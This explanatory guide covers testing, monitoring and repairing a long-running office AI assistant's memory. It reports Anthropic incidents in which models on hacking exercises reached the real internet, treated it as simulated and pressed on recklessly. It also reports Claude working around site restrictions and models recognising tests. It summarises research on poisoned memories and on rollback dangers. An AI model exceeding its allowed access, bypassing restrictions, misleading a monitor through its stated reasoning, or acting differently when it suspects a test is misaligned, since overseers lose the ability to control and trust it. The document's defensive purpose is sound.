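In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had missed that set of runs. The four incidents took place in seven runs, and a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

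In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had wrongly believed that everything was simulated. For its September assessment, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks.

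These models were doing hacking exercises without the usual safeguards, so the incidents provide little evidence about how often a copy of an office assistant would cause harm. They are much better evidence that a test environment can have an open connection for months without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that, outside those exercises, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have and worked around restrictions to reach data. The company judged the real-world impact minimal but cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

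Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for outside testers, and many of them would suit the office assistant's owner:

- Block the internet by default, allow a connection only to the model's own service, and keep the key for that service outside the test environment.
- Check that the environment is sealed before every test.
- State limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claiming that the agent has no access.
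- Monitor the run and end it if the agent goes outside its limits.

The owner should also replace every real credential in the copy with a fake one. A rule such as "use only the systems on this list" can also go in the live assistant's instructions, so that the rule doesn't reveal the test to the copy.

Anthropic also advises testers to confirm that each task is possible, because agents often look for other routes when a target is offline. An owner still needs some impossible tasks to see whether the assistant stops and asks, but should run them only after checking that the environment is sealed.

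The monitor should judge the agent's actions without relying on its explanations. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident, because the model had written in its reasoning that everything was simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

### Imitations that the agent recognises

A test environment sealed for safety may look artificial, and the agent may behave differently if it notices. In 2025, Anthropic decided not to report full results from a set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 that used many variants of three scenarios, because the model often said it was being tested. The company suspected that the model also recognised the scenarios when it did not say so.

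Recognising a test can make a model behave worse as well as better. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and ran each model through it 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was fake. They might therefore behave better with real systems, but they might also mistake a real system for a fake one, as Mythos 5 did.

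The office assistant's owner can build a more realistic test than a developer can, because the copy has months of real notes and the probes can imitate real mail. Some details could still reveal the test, such as a mailbox where every message arrived this morning, or customers who all write like a language model. To check for this, the owner can ask a separate copy of the model to sort a sample of real and imitation material. If it can reliably tell them apart, the imitation needs work. Even if it can't, the assistant may still recognize the test during a longer task.

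It is better to report runs in which the agent mentions a test separately from the other runs. Discarding them would not solve the problem, because the remaining runs could differ in other ways. Anthropic says that building tests that represent an AI system's behaviour in deployment is an open research problem, so an owner should not expect imitation systems alone to settle the question.

### Tracing an action to a stored note

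Between assessments, the owner can repeat some probes and check samples of real messages. These may reveal that something is wrong without showing which note caused it. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, describe a way to find out by replaying a task:

1. Return the agent to the moment before an action.
2. Have a language model rewrite one of the memories the agent retrieved, removing any suspected harmful instruction and keeping the useful facts.
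3. Let the agent finish the task with the original memory and, separately, with the rewritten one.
4. Compare the next action, whether an attack succeeded, whether the agent broke a rule and whether it completed the task.

If the agent sends data to an attacker when it has the original memory but not when it has the rewritten one, the original memory probably caused the leak. The researchers repeat each comparison three times and take the majority result, because an agent's behaviour varies from run to run.

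Replaying every action would be too slow for a working agent, so DriftGuard uses the replays to train a small model that predicts from the task so far whether a memory will cause trouble. When it flags a memory, a larger model rewrites that memory before the agent acts. This added about 1.5 seconds to each task, compared with 6 to 17 seconds for three other defences. Replaying tasks on the spot took roughly 20 times as long as DriftGuard.

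In one set of tasks, the DriftGuard defence cut the success rate of attacks using planted, dormant memories from 77.4% to 3.3%. It also raised the share of tasks the agent completed correctly from 11.5% to 56.1%. DriftGuard had the lowest attack success rate in all nine combinations of task set and attack.

Finding the harmful memories was harder. On the most difficult of three detection tests, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, only about 4% of the retrieved memories were harmful. When the detector wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless memories, it found 55% of the harmful ones, so about four in five flagged memories would be harmless. Rewriting a harmless memory may do little damage if the rewrite keeps the facts, but a person who had to check every flagged memory would spend most of their time on false alarms.

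Pan and colleagues use "memory drift" to mean that an adversarial or misleading memory changes what an agent does, and they tested only attacks. Their results don't show whether the detector would flag the office assistant applying an accurate note about one customer's discount to another customer. The method also changes only one memory at a time. If two notes both contain an instruction to hurry, rewriting either one may not change the assistant's behavior, so the method may miss both.

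The slow version may be more useful to the office assistant's owner than the trained detector. Suppose the assistant skipped a check on new bank details after retrieving four notes. Replaying the task three times with each note rewritten in turn, and three times with the originals, takes 15 runs, which is reasonable after a serious mistake. The owner would have to replace the comparison for attacks with one for this mistake, and would need a record of what the assistant retrieved and what its tools returned.

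### Choosing what to do next

The test results should determine how much the owner changes.

| Outcome | When it fits | What it costs | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | The November copy meets the pass mark, and the owner accepts what its access could do | Little | All accumulated state |
| Renew with fewer permissions | The work is good, but a mistake could cost too much | Some jobs become slower or need a person | Any harmful notes |
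| Restore an older memory | Failures began after a known date, and an earlier snapshot passes | Everything learned since that date | The present model, tools and permissions |
| Rebuild from a clean state | No recent snapshot passes, or nobody can explain the failures | Most of what the agent has learned | Permissions, unless the owner resets them too |

Cutting permissions is usually the best first response because it limits the harm even if the owner has misunderstood the cause. It can't fix bad advice in a message the assistant still has to write, so the owner may also need to change the memory.

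To restore an agent's memory, the owner needs a good earlier version. Su, Zuo and colleagues built software, described in *ChronoMem* (2026), that saves the whole memory after every write. A user can ask in ordinary language to undo a change, and the software looks for the matching version and makes it the only one the agent can read. Google's Vertex AI lets developers return a single memory to an earlier revision, but Su, Zuo and colleagues argue that some tasks, such as summarising a whole history, need every memory to come from the same point in time.

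With monthly snapshots, the owner can find when the failures began by testing the middle snapshot, then the middle of whichever half contains the change. Searching eight snapshots takes about three tests. This works only if the behaviour changed at a particular point. If the failure rate rose a little each month as notes accumulated, restoring an earlier snapshot would only postpone the problem until the memory grew again.

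Restoring everything also discards good notes. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a more selective repair in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*. Their software records which memories led to which actions and later memories. Once somebody identifies a faulty memory, the software deactivates whatever depended on it and has no other trusted support, then redoes only the affected work. In a controlled benchmark, this corrected 85.3% of failures immediately and kept every harmless memory, while the strongest alternative corrected 77.3%. But errors recurred in 26.6% of cases, more often than with that alternative, so the owner should repeat the failed probe after a repair and again some weeks later.

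### What restoring a memory does not undo

Restoring the assistant's memory from September does not undo the messages it sent in October, and ChronoMem does not try to reverse effects in outside systems. The assistant may also forget what it has done since September and do it again.

*ACRFence* (2026) tested this danger by restoring Claude Code, running the model Qwen3-32B, to a point just before an irreversible action, such as a payment. The agent repeated the action in all ten restored runs and in none of the ten runs without a restore. The payment system did not recognise the duplicate because the agent gave the second payment a new reference number. These tests covered attacks on an agent in the middle of a task, but a company could cause the same mistake by restoring an old memory after an ordinary fault. The office assistant's owner should give the restored version a list of the payments,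 messages and promises made since the snapshot.

Restoring a backup can also bring back old permissions. *ACRFence* describes an employee who restores an agent to its state right after a manager approved an action, then uses that approval for something else. If the office assistant's September backup includes settings and tokens as well as notes, restoring it could bring back the finance access that the owner has just removed. It is safer to back up memory separately and take permissions from the current approved list.

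The owner may also want to keep what the assistant learned from its mistakes. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a method that separates information that belongs to an abandoned attempt from lessons that should survive it. The method improved average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points over other methods. The experiments covered recovery within one long task. Identifying the lessons in two months of notes would be harder.

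### Whether to rebuild routinely

An owner could rebuild the assistant every quarter or every year without waiting for a failure. This would remove harmful notes that no probe had found, just as wiping a server removes a forgotten test account. The rebuilt assistant would also be much closer to a state that someone has assessed.

The disruption from a rebuild depends on how long the assistant takes to become useful again. If it needs six weeks to relearn the company's habits, it spends about 12% of the year relearning with yearly rebuilds and about 46% with quarterly ones. Customers also have to repeat things they have already said. Some of the lost notes may have prevented mistakes. An assistant that once sent Harlow's invoices to Leeds could do so again if it finds the old address in the mailbox before the new one.

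The owner can reduce the loss by moving lasting facts out of the memory before rebuilding. Customers' addresses belong in the database, and the company's rules belong in instructions that a person has written and reviewed. The owner can then check the remaining notes and copy over the few that are clearly useful. Copying all of them would bring the drift back. Having the old assistant summarise them could also bring it back, and a summary is harder to inspect than the notes themselves.

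An assistant that mostly handles separate requests may lose so little in a yearly rebuild that the rebuild is worth doing as a precaution. An agent that has followed a legal case or a large software project for months would lose much more, so its owner would usually do better to test it regularly, repair individual notes and rebuild only when those measures fail. Direct comparisons of routine rebuilding with regular repair are hard to find, so the owner has to estimate the effort and loss involved in each from the agent's own work.

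The assistant keeps its access when its memory is rebuilt, because its permissions are stored elsewhere. The mail service and the database still accept the same credentials, and the harness still applies the same rules. If the owner gives those credentials to an assistant with an empty memory, it can send mail and open customer records on its first day. It may be more dangerous than the old one, because it has lost notes such as "check with Priya before changing a customer's bank details".

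A full rebuild therefore also has to reset permissions. The owner revokes the old tokens, removes the old harness rules and creates a new account with only the access the assistant's current work requires. If the assistant needs more access later, the owner can grant it with an expiry date. The owner also has to check what the old assistant left in other systems, since the refund agent may still be reading its summaries from the shared folder.
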